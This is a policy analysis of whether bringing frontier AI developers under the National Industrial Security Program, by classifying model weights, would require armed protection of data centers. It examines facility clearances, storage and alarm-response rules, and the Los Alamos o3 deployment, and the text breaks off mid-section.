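# Facility Clearances and Armed Guards: What the Rules for Cleared Defense Contractors Would Mean for AI Developers

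## Model weights, secrecy rules and armed guards: the background

Private companies in the United States do much of the government's secret work, such as designing aircraft, building satellites and writing software for intelligence agencies. They often do it in buildings they own or rent, and a federal program sets the rules for keeping the secrets safe. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, also have secrets that foreign intelligence services want, but for the most part they decide for themselves how to protect them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business judgment. One way would be to bring AI developers under the rules that already bind defense contractors.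 One question is whether those rules would put armed guards with real legal powers around the computers that hold an AI model.

### What weights are and why a copy is worth stealing

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting an enormous body of text, images or other data. Anyone who copies the trained weights has the model.

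The research organization RAND (2024) explains that model weights are attractive to steal because they cost far more to make than to use. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of processor-years and a reported $78 million; Google's Gemini Ultra took nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids paying for training, data collection and research, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

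A stolen copy also comes without the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, made this point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for customers who ask for help with, say, a weapon, but it cannot watch someone who runs the model on their own machines. Training can also make a model refuse certain requests, but a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make the stolen model worthless. Nevo thought this was a fair point about economic competition, though a theft might still save the thief years. Nevo thought it mattered much less for someone who wanted to use the model to do something terrible, because the model would still be able to do it after a better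 one came out.

Leaks have happened. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day got out for good, and it cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once they have, guarding any particular copy is pointless, so the whole discussion concerns weights that a developer keeps to itself.)

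Stealing weights, unlike stealing gold or plutonium, leaves the original in place, and the copy usually goes out over a network. The files run to terabytes, which helps the defender a little because a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block. But AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and only two of them, "armed break-in" and "military takeover", involve armed force by definition. Most of the rest are hacking, bribery, eavesdropping and tampering with suppliers. Nevo illustrates the risk from employees with a chief executive who has fifty people with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure of each. If they make up their minds independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, a little over a third. Armed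 guards do very little to prevent such leaks, but RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so guarding the site still matters.

### Where the weights sit

Weights are mostly stored in data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of specialized chips where developers train and run models. In a talk on data center security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that some copies were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that he expected developers to move them back to the data centers. Even in data centers, weights are rarely kept as a single copy in one room. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, service to the public, and installation on a customer's own premises.

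The developer often does not own the building. It may rent computing from a cloud provider or lease a whole site, and the landlord may even be a competitor. In July 2026, Anthropic and Meta, which both train large models, were reportedly discussing a $10 billion data center lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). So one company can own the weights, another can own the building, and a third can employ the guards. Any rule about "the facility" has to fit that arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the sites that train frontier models as a separate class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in one place, and it names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the threats of concern.

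### RAND's security levels

RAND grades defenses by the attackers they can probably stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professionals who go after easy targets, and at SL3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 covers the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, which the top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most of them.

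Guarding increases with the security level. An SL2 data center has guards and admits only authorized people. SL3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders, SL4 adds more guarding by people and machines, and SL5 significantly increases guarding again and supervises everyone who enters. The SL5 benchmark also calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments. RAND offers these benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime, and they have no legal force of their own.

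The experts behind the security levels disagree about the top of the scale. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated from conversations with the companies that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. That estimate is now a year and a half old. The scale is still in use. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, put a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centers, and a cross-industry task force published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March.

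### The asset, the duty and the power

In 2025 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos installed OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer, which runs on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to a press account quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The classified network, locked cases and armed guards need not go together in law, so each raises a separate question.

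- The asset: what does the law protect? It might be a file, a material, a building or a person.
- The duty: what protection must the holder of the asset provide? Locks, alarms, background checks and guards are all possible answers.
- The power: what may the people who do the protecting lawfully do? They may or may not have the right to carry a rifle, to arrest an intruder, or to shoot one.

Cash in a bank shows that an asset's legal protection, its holder's duty to secure it and a guard's powers are separate matters. Federal law protects the cash by making bank robbery a crime. Federal regulations under the Bank Protection Act of 1968 require the bank to run a security program with a responsible officer, a vault or safe, an alarm and tamper-resistant locks. The required minimum does not include an armed guard, so the bank decides whether to hire one. A guard's powers come mainly from the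 state, which may license the guard to carry a pistol. In most states the guard otherwise has roughly the same powers as any private citizen to detain a robber or fight back. The federal law against bank robbery does not give the guard any additional powers.

The separation is even clearer once the cash leaves the building. An armored-car crew carries the same money across a state line, but its members' weapons licenses come from particular states, and before 1993 the next state did not have to honor them. That year Congress passed the Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act, which lets a crew member with a qualifying license from one state work armed in the others. The act changed what the crews could lawfully do without changing how the money was protected as an asset.

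The same questions apply to an AI developer. The asset might be only the weights, or it might also include the methods for training them, which RAND (2026) has since added to its framework. The government can impose a duty to protect the asset through rules unrelated to official secrecy. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American regimes that hold companies to security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strongest option for AI is a new act of Congress that would bind every developer of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. Such an act could demand a great deal of a developer's security staff, but unless it also addressed their powers, they could still have only those of an ordinary licensed guard.

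### Why defense contractors are the obvious comparison

Among private firms with something dangerous to protect, defense contractors look most like AI developers. They have shareholders and competitors, work on private land with their own employees, and worry about foreign intelligence services. They also hold state secrets, which the government allows once it has granted them a facility clearance, its finding that a firm is eligible for access to classified information. The US government has run this arrangement for decades without taking over the companies, which makes it an appealing model for anyone who thinks AI developers need protection on the scale of a state but does not want the state to own them.

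The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include vetting of personnel, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". Companies can decline the help, and the memorandum gives nobody a new power to carry arms.

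Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes much further. Arnold, a political scientist who has written critically about government secrecy, argues that advanced AI laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs more than drug companies, and that disclosure rules cannot defend them against a hostile state. For the highest-risk models, Arnold wants government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new classification system that would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold does not propose armed guards, though readers will probably picture them when they see state secrets and nuclear facilities mentioned in the same argument.

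Guards aside, the comparison between cleared defense contractors and AI developers has weak points. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign citizens in technical posts that would otherwise be hard to fill. Thiergart also expects that splitting information into tight compartments would reduce these companies' productivity too much. In addition, a contractor typically receives classified information from the government or produces it under a government contract, while a frontier developer trains its weights with its own money and for its own customers.

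### The inference

The thought that links secrecy to guns usually goes unspoken, so it helps to write it out. Classified information here means information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order, or protected by the Atomic Energy Act. The federal program for such information in private hands is the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), and its regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, is the NISP rule. The inference then has four premises:

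1. The government can classify the weights of a privately trained model.
2. A developer that holds classified weights must obtain a facility clearance and follow the NISP rule.
3. The NISP rule requires armed protection for the place where classified material sits.
4. The people who provide that protection have special authority, meaning legal power to carry arms, make arrests or use force beyond what state law gives an ordinary licensed guard.

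Conclusion: classifying model weights would bring armed protection with it.

Premise 1 is about the asset, premises 2 and 3 are about the duty, and premise 4 is about the power. The conclusion needs all four. If they hold, a president who wanted armed protection around the leading AI data centers could largely achieve it by classifying what is inside them. If premise 3 or 4 fails, classification might still help protect against spies and careless employees, but some other law would have to provide for the guns and the authority to use them.

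The term "armed protection" also has two meanings. It can mean a guard with a state license and a pistol, whom a developer can generally hire today without classifying anything. It can also mean a force with special authority, which is what people have in mind when they compare an AI data center to a nuclear site. The inference is interesting only in the second sense. The two are easy to confuse because a visitor at the gate of a defense plant sees a uniform and a holster either way.

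## What a facility clearance is and what it attaches to

Despite its name, a facility clearance belongs to an organization, either a whole company or part of one, and not to a building. It covers classified information up to a certain level. Whether a developer with a clearance must protect its model weights depends on how a company comes under the NISP rule and what the rule requires it to protect.

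### From the executive order to the contract

Various federal agencies used to run separate security programs for their contractors. In January 1993, President George H. W. Bush replaced these with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). *Executive Order 12829*, which created the program, requires contractors to safeguard classified information "in a manner equivalent to its protection within the executive branch".

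An executive order instructs the executive branch, so applying it to a private company takes two more steps. The first is 32 CFR Part 2004, *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), which requires agencies to put a standard security clause in every contract that involves access to classified information. The agency must also specify what is classified and where the company may see or store it. The second is the NISP rule, 32 CFR Part 117, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which the clause requires the company to follow. The Defense Department published the rule in December 2020.

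So a company normally comes under the rule by agreeing to something. Under the 1993 order, even government inspections must be based on the terms of a contract, license, grant or regulation. Section 117.2 of the rule has one looser provision, which covers classified information "furnished to a contractor" outside any contract. But the rule uses "contractor" to mean an entity that already has a clearance, and information that a company produced itself was not furnished to it.

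This weakens premise 2, the claim that a developer holding classified weights must get a clearance and follow the NISP rule. If the government classified the weights of a developer with no classified contracts (whether it could is discussed later), the rule would not obviously bind that developer. The government would probably need an agreement with the company or a new legal instrument.

Five cognizant security agencies oversee the companies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Defense acts through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of all classified federal contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency. Energy and the NRC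 keep control of information under the Atomic Energy Act, and the Director of National Intelligence keeps control of intelligence sources and methods.

In a more unusual arrangement, Homeland Security shares classified warnings about cyberattacks with critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and power plant owners, that have no classified contracts. These companies may see the information but do not store it, and their eligibility does not count as a facility clearance. An AI developer that qualified could receive classified threat briefings in the same way.

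### Who counts as a contractor

In ordinary speech a defense contractor is any company that sells to the Pentagon. Section 117.3, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, uses three narrower terms:

- A contractor is any industrial, educational, commercial or other entity to which a cognizant security agency has granted eligibility for access to classified information. A company that sells the Army boots and has no clearance is not a contractor in this sense, while a university with a clearance is. The term never refers to individual employees.
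- A cleared defense contractor is a contractor, cleared under the NISP, that has classified contracts with the Department of Defense. A company that does classified work only for the Department of Energy is therefore a contractor but not a cleared defense contractor.
- A classified contract is any contract, license, agreement or grant that a contractor cannot perform without access to classified information. The contract document itself may be entirely public. The same requirements apply during bidding and negotiation.

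These definitions cover organizations ranging from a one-person entity with a single classified contract to some of the largest companies in the country, according to the preamble to the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020).

### How a company gets a clearance and keeps it

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (Code of Federal Regulations, § 117.9) requires a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The company must also need access to classified information for a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. A developer that wanted a clearance only because its own weights were valuable would not qualify.

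The agency then checks that the company exists under American law, is located in the United States or its territories, and has a record of integrity and lawful conduct.

Every contractor has a senior management official with ultimate authority over the operation, a facility security officer who directs the security measures, and an official who runs the insider threat program. All three need personal clearances at the same level as the company's, though in a small company one employee may fill more than one post. The agency can also require clearances of other influential owners and executives, or it can let the board exclude them by formally resolving that they will have no access to classified information and cannot adversely affect classified work. A director who could not get a clearance therefore does not necessarily prevent the company from getting one.

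Foreign ownership, control or influence gets a separate review. The company fills in a Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. The agency asks whether a foreign interest could use shares, contracts, board seats or other means to reach classified information or disrupt classified work. It also considers the foreign country's record of espionage against American targets. If it finds such influence, a company seeking its first clearance stays ineligible until it adopts a remedy that satisfies the agency. For foreign ownership, the Code of Federal Regulations describes a scale of remedies:

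- If the foreign shareholder is too small to elect a director, a board resolution that shuts the shareholder out of classified information may be enough.
- If the shareholder has a right to a board seat but not control, the parties may sign a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared American on the board as an outside director.
- If the foreign owner is in effective control, a special security agreement can leave it a voice on the board but no majority. Access to Top Secret and certain other sensitive categories then generally requires a further finding that it serves the national interest.
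- Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands its votes to cleared American citizens and keeps little more than the financial benefit.

Foreign loans and income require other measures, such as paying off a debt, finding customers elsewhere or separating the unit that does classified work. For an AI developer with large foreign investors, this review could be the most intrusive part of the process, because it concerns control of the whole company.

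The company also signs a security agreement, which the NISP rule lists in § 117.5 as the "DoD Security Agreement" rather than among the steps in § 117.9. By signing, the company agrees to follow the rule and admit inspectors.

Inspection then continues for as long as the clearance lasts. The company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior official must certify the result in writing. DCSA also reviews the company, sometimes without notice, and Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. GAO found that DCSA falls well short of that. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, some of them remote. At that rate, the average facility would get a review about every two years and eight months. DCSA officials said that each year of delay left them with 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities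 to find.

The recorded weaknesses are mostly administrative. Of 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, about 82 percent concerned procedures, training, decisions about who gets access, reporting, or the security of information systems. Most of the 815 security violations open at some time in fiscal 2025 were reported by the contractors themselves and involved classified information on an unclassified system. An AI developer could learn useful habits from such a program, but its inspectors spend little effort on whether a site could repel an attack.

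Section 117.9 sets no deadline for deciding on a clearance. Under Part 2004, contracting offices are to allow enough lead time and may award a contract before the decision, but the company cannot begin the classified portions until then. The agency may also grant interim eligibility while its investigations continue.

As of July 2026, the eligibility sections had not been amended in 2025 or 2026. But Congress set up a pilot program for shared classified computing in section 874 of the 2025 defense authorization act. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) describes the program as a way for small contractors and universities to do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building expensive cleared facilities of their own.

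### Access without storage

A facility clearance allows a company's cleared employees to see classified information when their work requires it. The company needs a second approval to keep classified material on its own premises, and the agency examines the company's safes, rooms and other safeguards before granting that approval. Part 2004 of the Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes between the two as access and possession.

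Many cleared companies are not approved to store classified material. GAO reports about 5,000 "non-possessing" facilities, or 40 percent of the program, whose employees do their classified work at government sites or other contractors' premises. DCSA officials also gave a figure of about 8,000 such "access-elsewhere" facilities, so the share may be higher. The rules on containers, alarms and response times in the next section apply where classified material is present, and thousands of these companies have none on their premises. Contractor employees working inside a government facility follow that facility's security procedures.

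### What the duties follow

The central duty in the NISP rule is that contractors "will protect all classified information" that they possess or have access to. An aircraft maker that designs both a classified radar and a civilian jet must meet federal standards for protecting the radar drawings. It can decide for itself how well to protect the jet drawings, even if a rival would pay more for them. The clearance belongs to the company as a whole, but the duties apply to the classified drawings, wherever the company keeps or sends them.

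The rule does not cover controlled unclassified information, such as certain technical data, which agencies must safeguard even though it is not classified. Compliance with the requirements for this information is outside the NISP, although inspectors may assess it during the same visit. A developer's commercial weights are not controlled unclassified information either, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made or held for one.

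Some duties extend beyond classified areas. A contractor must tell the FBI about suspected espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its locations. Reviewers may examine all areas under the company's control, and cleared defense contractors must report some cyber incidents on unclassified systems. A spy caught by the insider-threat program might also have been after commercial secrets. These measures help protect the rest of the company's property through reporting and monitoring, but the NISP rule sets no standard for the locks, walls or guards around unclassified property.

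A developer's corporate structure can also limit what the rule covers. When a subsidiary does all the classified work, the agency may exclude the parent company from access to classified information instead of clearing it. A developer could set up such a subsidiary for its government business and leave the weights, the training clusters and most of the staff with the parent. Only the subsidiary would then be a contractor under the rule, even though the parent owns the weights.

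### AI developers with classified work

Several frontier developers already work for the military. In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help develop AI for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with the four companies, and Biddle called the relationship intimate (2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

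Some of this work is classified. By June 2026 the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Anthropic's Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was almost finished. OpenAI has its own contract for classified deployment, and in *Our agreement with the Department of War* it promises "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government, with cleared safety researchers also involved.

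It is harder to tell from public sources which developers hold facility clearances, partly because § 117.9 forbids a contractor to use its clearance for advertising or promotion. It may still advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Cleared engineers are good evidence that their employer has a facility clearance, since a contractor can give employees access only up to the level of its own eligibility. But they are not conclusive evidence, because an agency can grant access to particular individuals outside the NISP, and a cleared subsidiary or partner might hold the contract.

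Suppose, though, that all four companies have Top Secret clearances. If a developer's models run on a government network and its engineers work there, the government or its computing provider houses the classified material, and the developer may not need storage approval. If a developer keeps classified data at its own site, it must protect that data and the systems that process it, which may occupy a single room. In either case, the NISP rule does not cover the data center where the developer trains its next commercial model.

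### The weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI's work at Los Alamos is a rare public case of the same weights in both settings. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install its model on the Venado supercomputer, which would serve researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos announced in January 2025 that Venado would move to a classified network.

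The story of the locked briefcases and armed security comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). In the passage van der Weij quotes, the weights arrived in May 2025, and researchers first used the system for a wide range of science. Venado moved to the secure network in August so that it could be used for weapons research. If those dates are right, the armed escort brought a commercial product to a machine that was not yet on the classified network. In that case, the NISP rule is unlikely to explain the armed security, and OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to want it.

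After Venado moved, the copy on it was among the best-protected AI weights in the world. Los Alamos National Laboratory listed the aging of plutonium and defenses against biological threats among the machine's new subjects. The government owns the site, and a later section describes its guards' legal powers. All this protection exists because of the laboratory's secrets, and it also covers the weights because they are stored in the same place.

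OpenAI went on selling access to its commercial copies of o3 from ordinary data centers, and the Los Alamos arrangement added no requirements for those data centers. The two sets of copies could also come to differ in legal status. Under the rule, anyone who incorporates classified information in new material, or restates it in a new form, has to mark the result as classified. If the laboratory trained its copy further on weapons data, the altered weights might well become classified, but the original weights would be no more secret than before.

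*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that classified nuclear weapons systems sit on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Much AI work, such as training and collaboration in the cloud, takes place in less restricted environments. As the laboratories' systems become harder to penetrate, CSIS expects attackers to turn to softer targets among their partners. An attacker who wants only the model weights would do better to steal a less protected copy.

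### Losing the clearance

The NISP rule's main sanction is to take away eligibility, and with it the classified business. The agency can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from bidding on or winning new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. If the company cannot or will not protect classified information, the agency can revoke the clearance altogether. (Criminal statutes punish people who leak secrets, whatever happens to their employer's clearance.)

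Revocation could put a company out of business if it depends on secret aircraft or satellite work. A frontier developer that sells mostly to businesses and the public has much less to lose. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how such a developer might respond, although the dispute was not about a facility clearance. Tech Times reported that Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the defense secretary labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the department began replacing its model. Anthropic contested the label, but it had been willing to risk its classified work over the terms of use. A developer that found the security rules too burdensome might also be willing to risk its classified work.

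A company whose clearance ends must also return its classified material to the government or dispose of it as instructed. This rule makes sense for documents that an agency lent out. But if the government had classified weights that a developer trained with its own money, the developer would have to surrender or destroy its main product when its clearance ended.

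## What the rules require when an alarm sounds

Premise 3 of the inference was that the NISP rule requires armed protection for the place where classified material is kept. Such a requirement would belong in § 117.15 (*Safeguarding classified information*) or in 32 CFR 2001.43 (*Storage*), to which § 117.15 refers contractors for the details of storage. The storage and alarm provisions in these two sections never mention a weapon. They specify how a contractor must lock up classified material, how often someone must check on it, and within how many minutes someone must respond to an alarm.

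### Storage and response times

A contractor may keep classified material in a safe or cabinet whose model the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, has approved. It may also use a vault that meets a federal construction standard, or an open storage area, which is a room built to a set standard where the material may be kept outside a safe. An AI developer with classified weights would probably need an open storage area or something like it, because its servers would run day and night and take up too much space for a safe.

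For the more sensitive material, § 2001.43 requires a supplemental control in addition to a lock. This can be a regular inspection, an alarm or, in some cases, security-in-depth. Security-in-depth means surrounding a room or container with layers of control, such as a fence, a staffed lobby and locked corridors, to raise the chance of detecting an intruder early. The table also gives the times for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings accredited for the most tightly held intelligence information.

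| Material and where it is | Supplemental control |
|---|---|
| Top Secret, in an approved container | Any one of: an inspection every 2 hours; an alarm with responders arriving within 15 minutes; security-in-depth plus a lock that meets a named federal specification |
| Top Secret, in an open storage area with security-in-depth | Alarm, with responders arriving within 15 minutes |
| Top Secret, in an open storage area without security-in-depth | Alarm, with responders arriving within 5 minutes |
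| Secret, in an approved container or vault | None |
| Secret, in an open storage area (which must have security-in-depth) | Either an inspection every 4 hours or an alarm with responders arriving within 30 minutes |
| Confidential | None |
| SCIF in the United States, material locked in containers | Alarm, with responders arriving within 15 minutes |
| SCIF in the United States, open storage | Alarm, with responders arriving within 15 minutes if there is security-in-depth and 5 minutes if not |

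Any employee with a Secret clearance can carry out the inspections, so the company does not need a guard for them. A company that keeps its Top Secret papers in an approved safe with the specified lock, inside a building with security-in-depth, needs neither inspections nor an alarm for that safe, so it has no response time to meet.

The limits are also flexible. Under § 117.15, the agency that oversees a contractor may allow up to 30 minutes for Top Secret material when traffic or distance legitimately prevents a faster response. Responders must meet the limit in only 80 percent of cases, so a site with 50 alarms in a year could answer ten of them late and still comply.

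The SCIF times come from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which implements the intelligence directive ICD 705. The slightly later version 1.5.1, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, repeats them. In May 2026 the center withdrew a planning requirement for upgrades to existing SCIFs. According to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), version 1.5.1 remained in force and a revision was forthcoming.

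A developer who followed RAND's SL5 benchmark, with its Top Secret standard of protection, would face much stricter rules on construction, wiring and access in a SCIF than in an ordinary open storage area. An unoccupied SCIF must also have an alarm, and periodic inspections can't replace it. But inside the United States, responders have at least as much time to arrive as they do for other Top Secret material.

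### From the alarm to the report

When a sensor trips in a contractor's open storage area, the signal goes to a monitoring station, which may belong to the contractor or to an alarm company. An employee there with a Secret clearance sends responders to look. The time limit runs from when the alarm registers until the responders arrive.

Section 117.15 requires responders to find out whether anyone has broken in and, "if possible", to "assist" in catching whoever did. If the alarm resets in a reasonable time and they see no damage, they do not have to go inside. If it does not reset and they do see damage, the contractor or its alarm company must send a team with clearances, and the responders already there must stay until it arrives. If the cleared team takes more than an hour to arrive, the overseeing agency must receive a report by the close of the next business day.

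A similar rule covers uncleared guards sent by a commercial alarm company. They must stay until a cleared representative of the contractor arrives, or for at least an hour, whichever comes first. If no representative has come by then, the monitoring station has to report the date and time of the alarm and the name of the representative it contacted. The station also keeps a record of each alarm for 12 months, with the names of the responders, the times they set out and arrived, and what they found.

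Of the two tasks, only finding out what happened is unconditional. The words "if possible" limit the duty to help catch an intruder, and "assist" suggests that somebody else, presumably the police, makes the arrest. The regulation measures arrival in minutes, but it sets no standard for the apprehension. (What a guard may lawfully do to hold someone is a matter for the next section.)

The rules for a SCIF are somewhat stricter. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires responders to treat every alarm as an unauthorized entry until someone resolves it. They must take "appropriate steps to safeguard the SCIF" until a person with the right intelligence access arrives to inspect the inside, normally within 60 minutes. A written support agreement determines which steps they can take. If the alarm system fails, either people with that access must occupy the SCIF until the system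 works again, or a guard or response force must watch the perimeter continuously.

Most of these provisions are written for rooms that are empty at night. Section 117.15 requires the alarm to be on only when no cleared personnel are in the area, and it does not require end-of-day security checks during continuous 24-hour operations. A data center with cleared technicians on every shift might rarely turn the alarm on, and the technicians would then be the main safeguard. The SCIF specification covers continuously staffed rooms in its chapter on overseas sites. For these rooms it requires a response within five minutes and, in the countries with the most serious technical threats, a duress alarm that staff can use to call for help.

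### Who may answer the alarm

Section 117.15 allows several kinds of responder and sets different conditions for each:

- The contractor's own guards. If the contractor runs its own monitoring station, they need Secret clearances, and there must be enough of them to investigate each alarm immediately.
- Guards from a commercial alarm company. They need clearances only if they have both the ability and the responsibility to reach the classified material, for example because they hold keys to the building.
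- Guards from a subcontractor, who must work under a classified contract with the alarm company or with the cleared facility.
- Local police. When they are the primary responders, the contractor must obtain written assurance from the police department about its ability to arrive within the required time.
- The contractor's cleared employees, if the overseeing agency approves the procedure and they can meet the minimum requirements for a response.

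The police are the only people on this list who can be expected to arrive armed. The rule probably requires the assurance in writing because a contractor cannot give them orders. Where no private service can respond in time and the contractor has no practical way to set up a guard force, the agency may approve an alarm wired directly to a police station or an emergency dispatch center. The people who monitor it there do not need clearances. When it sounds, a contractor representative must go to the site immediately, investigate and secure the classified material.

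If a contractor cannot get guards from any source and the police department will not agree to respond, the agency may, as a last resort, approve cleared employees "as the sole means of response", so an engineer who lives nearby could be the one who answers the alarm.

An unarmed engineer can therefore satisfy the response requirement, and premise 3 is false as a claim about these provisions. Many cleared contractors may still employ armed guards, by choice or because a contract requires them. An agency might also argue that the general duty in § 117.15, to give classified information protection "sufficient to reasonably protect it from loss or compromise", requires armed guards at an exceptionally valuable site. That argument would be hard to make because the section describes responders in such detail without mentioning weapons.

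### How alarms took over from patrols

These rules once relied more on guards. The Department of Defense's *NISP Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, first issued in 1995, let contractors keep using security guards as supplemental protection if they already had approval to do so. The guards had to patrol every two hours for Top Secret material and every four hours for Secret. For storage approved from then on, the manual required alarms as supplemental protection, except for safes and vaults that had a lock of the specified type and stood in an area with security-in-depth.

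The manual also let an automated entry system replace the guard at the door of a closed area, the term for a room for material that would not fit in a safe. The system could admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and turn away an authorized one no more than once in 1,000. If an alarm broke down, patrols resumed outside working hours until someone repaired it, unless a cleared employee stayed at the site.

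One stated aim of the manual was to save money. In the foreword, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Deutch wrote of "eliminating unnecessary costs while protecting vital information and technologies". The manual also barred waivers that would impose stricter protection than it specified for each level of classification, so it set both a minimum and a maximum for what officials could demand of a contractor.

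Alarms also detect intruders sooner than patrols do. If patrols come every four hours and an intruder gets in at a random moment, the next patrol will be two hours away on average. With an alarm and a 30-minute response, someone should be there within half an hour. According to a Defense Department checklist for secure rooms in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), an alarm is often the best supplemental measure because it allows immediate detection and response. Under the checklist, inspections every four hours may be adequate if a risk assessment supports them.

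The description of the responders' job has hardly changed since the 1995 manual. A note in that manual described the "primary purpose" of any response team as finding out whether there had been an intrusion and, if possible, helping to catch the intruders. The manual also included the 80 percent figure, taken from the standards of Underwriters Laboratories, a company that tests and certifies safety equipment. It added a requirement that a guard or cleared employee get to the site every time, even if late.

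The current rules are looser than the manual in some ways and stricter in others. The manual set a single response limit of 15 minutes, while the current rules allow 30 minutes for Secret material but only five for Top Secret material in open storage without security-in-depth. The manual accepted police as responders only as an exception. Periodic inspections are an option again, but § 2001.43 lets any employee with a Secret clearance do them, so this change has not brought the guards back.

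In the same year the department proposed new rules for classified material in its own hands. The Department of Defense's *Information Security Program Regulation* (1995) would have required an alarm or a guard for Top Secret material in unoccupied places outside the government's control. Security forces would have had 15 minutes to respond to an alarm there and 45 minutes for Secret material. The proposal referred readers to a separate directive on the use of force to protect classified information, so the department kept storage standards and rules on force in different documents even for its own secrets. None of the eleven chapters of the contractors' manual deals with force.

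### Whether help arrives in time

Whether a 15-minute response can stop an intruder depends on how long the intruder needs. Engineers who design protection for high-value sites check whether the response is timely, which in Sandia National Laboratories' terms means quick enough to stop the adversaries after detecting them, given the barriers they still have to defeat. Let *r* be the time from detection to the responders' arrival, and *d* the time the intruder still needs at the moment of detection. The responders can interrupt the intruder only if *r* is less than *d*.

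Barriers that an intruder passes before anyone notices do not count toward *d*. A thick wall without a sensor may delay an intruder for an hour, but nobody is responding during that hour. The point at which the intruder has finished also depends on the crime, because a thief has to get away with the material, while a saboteur only has to cause the damage.

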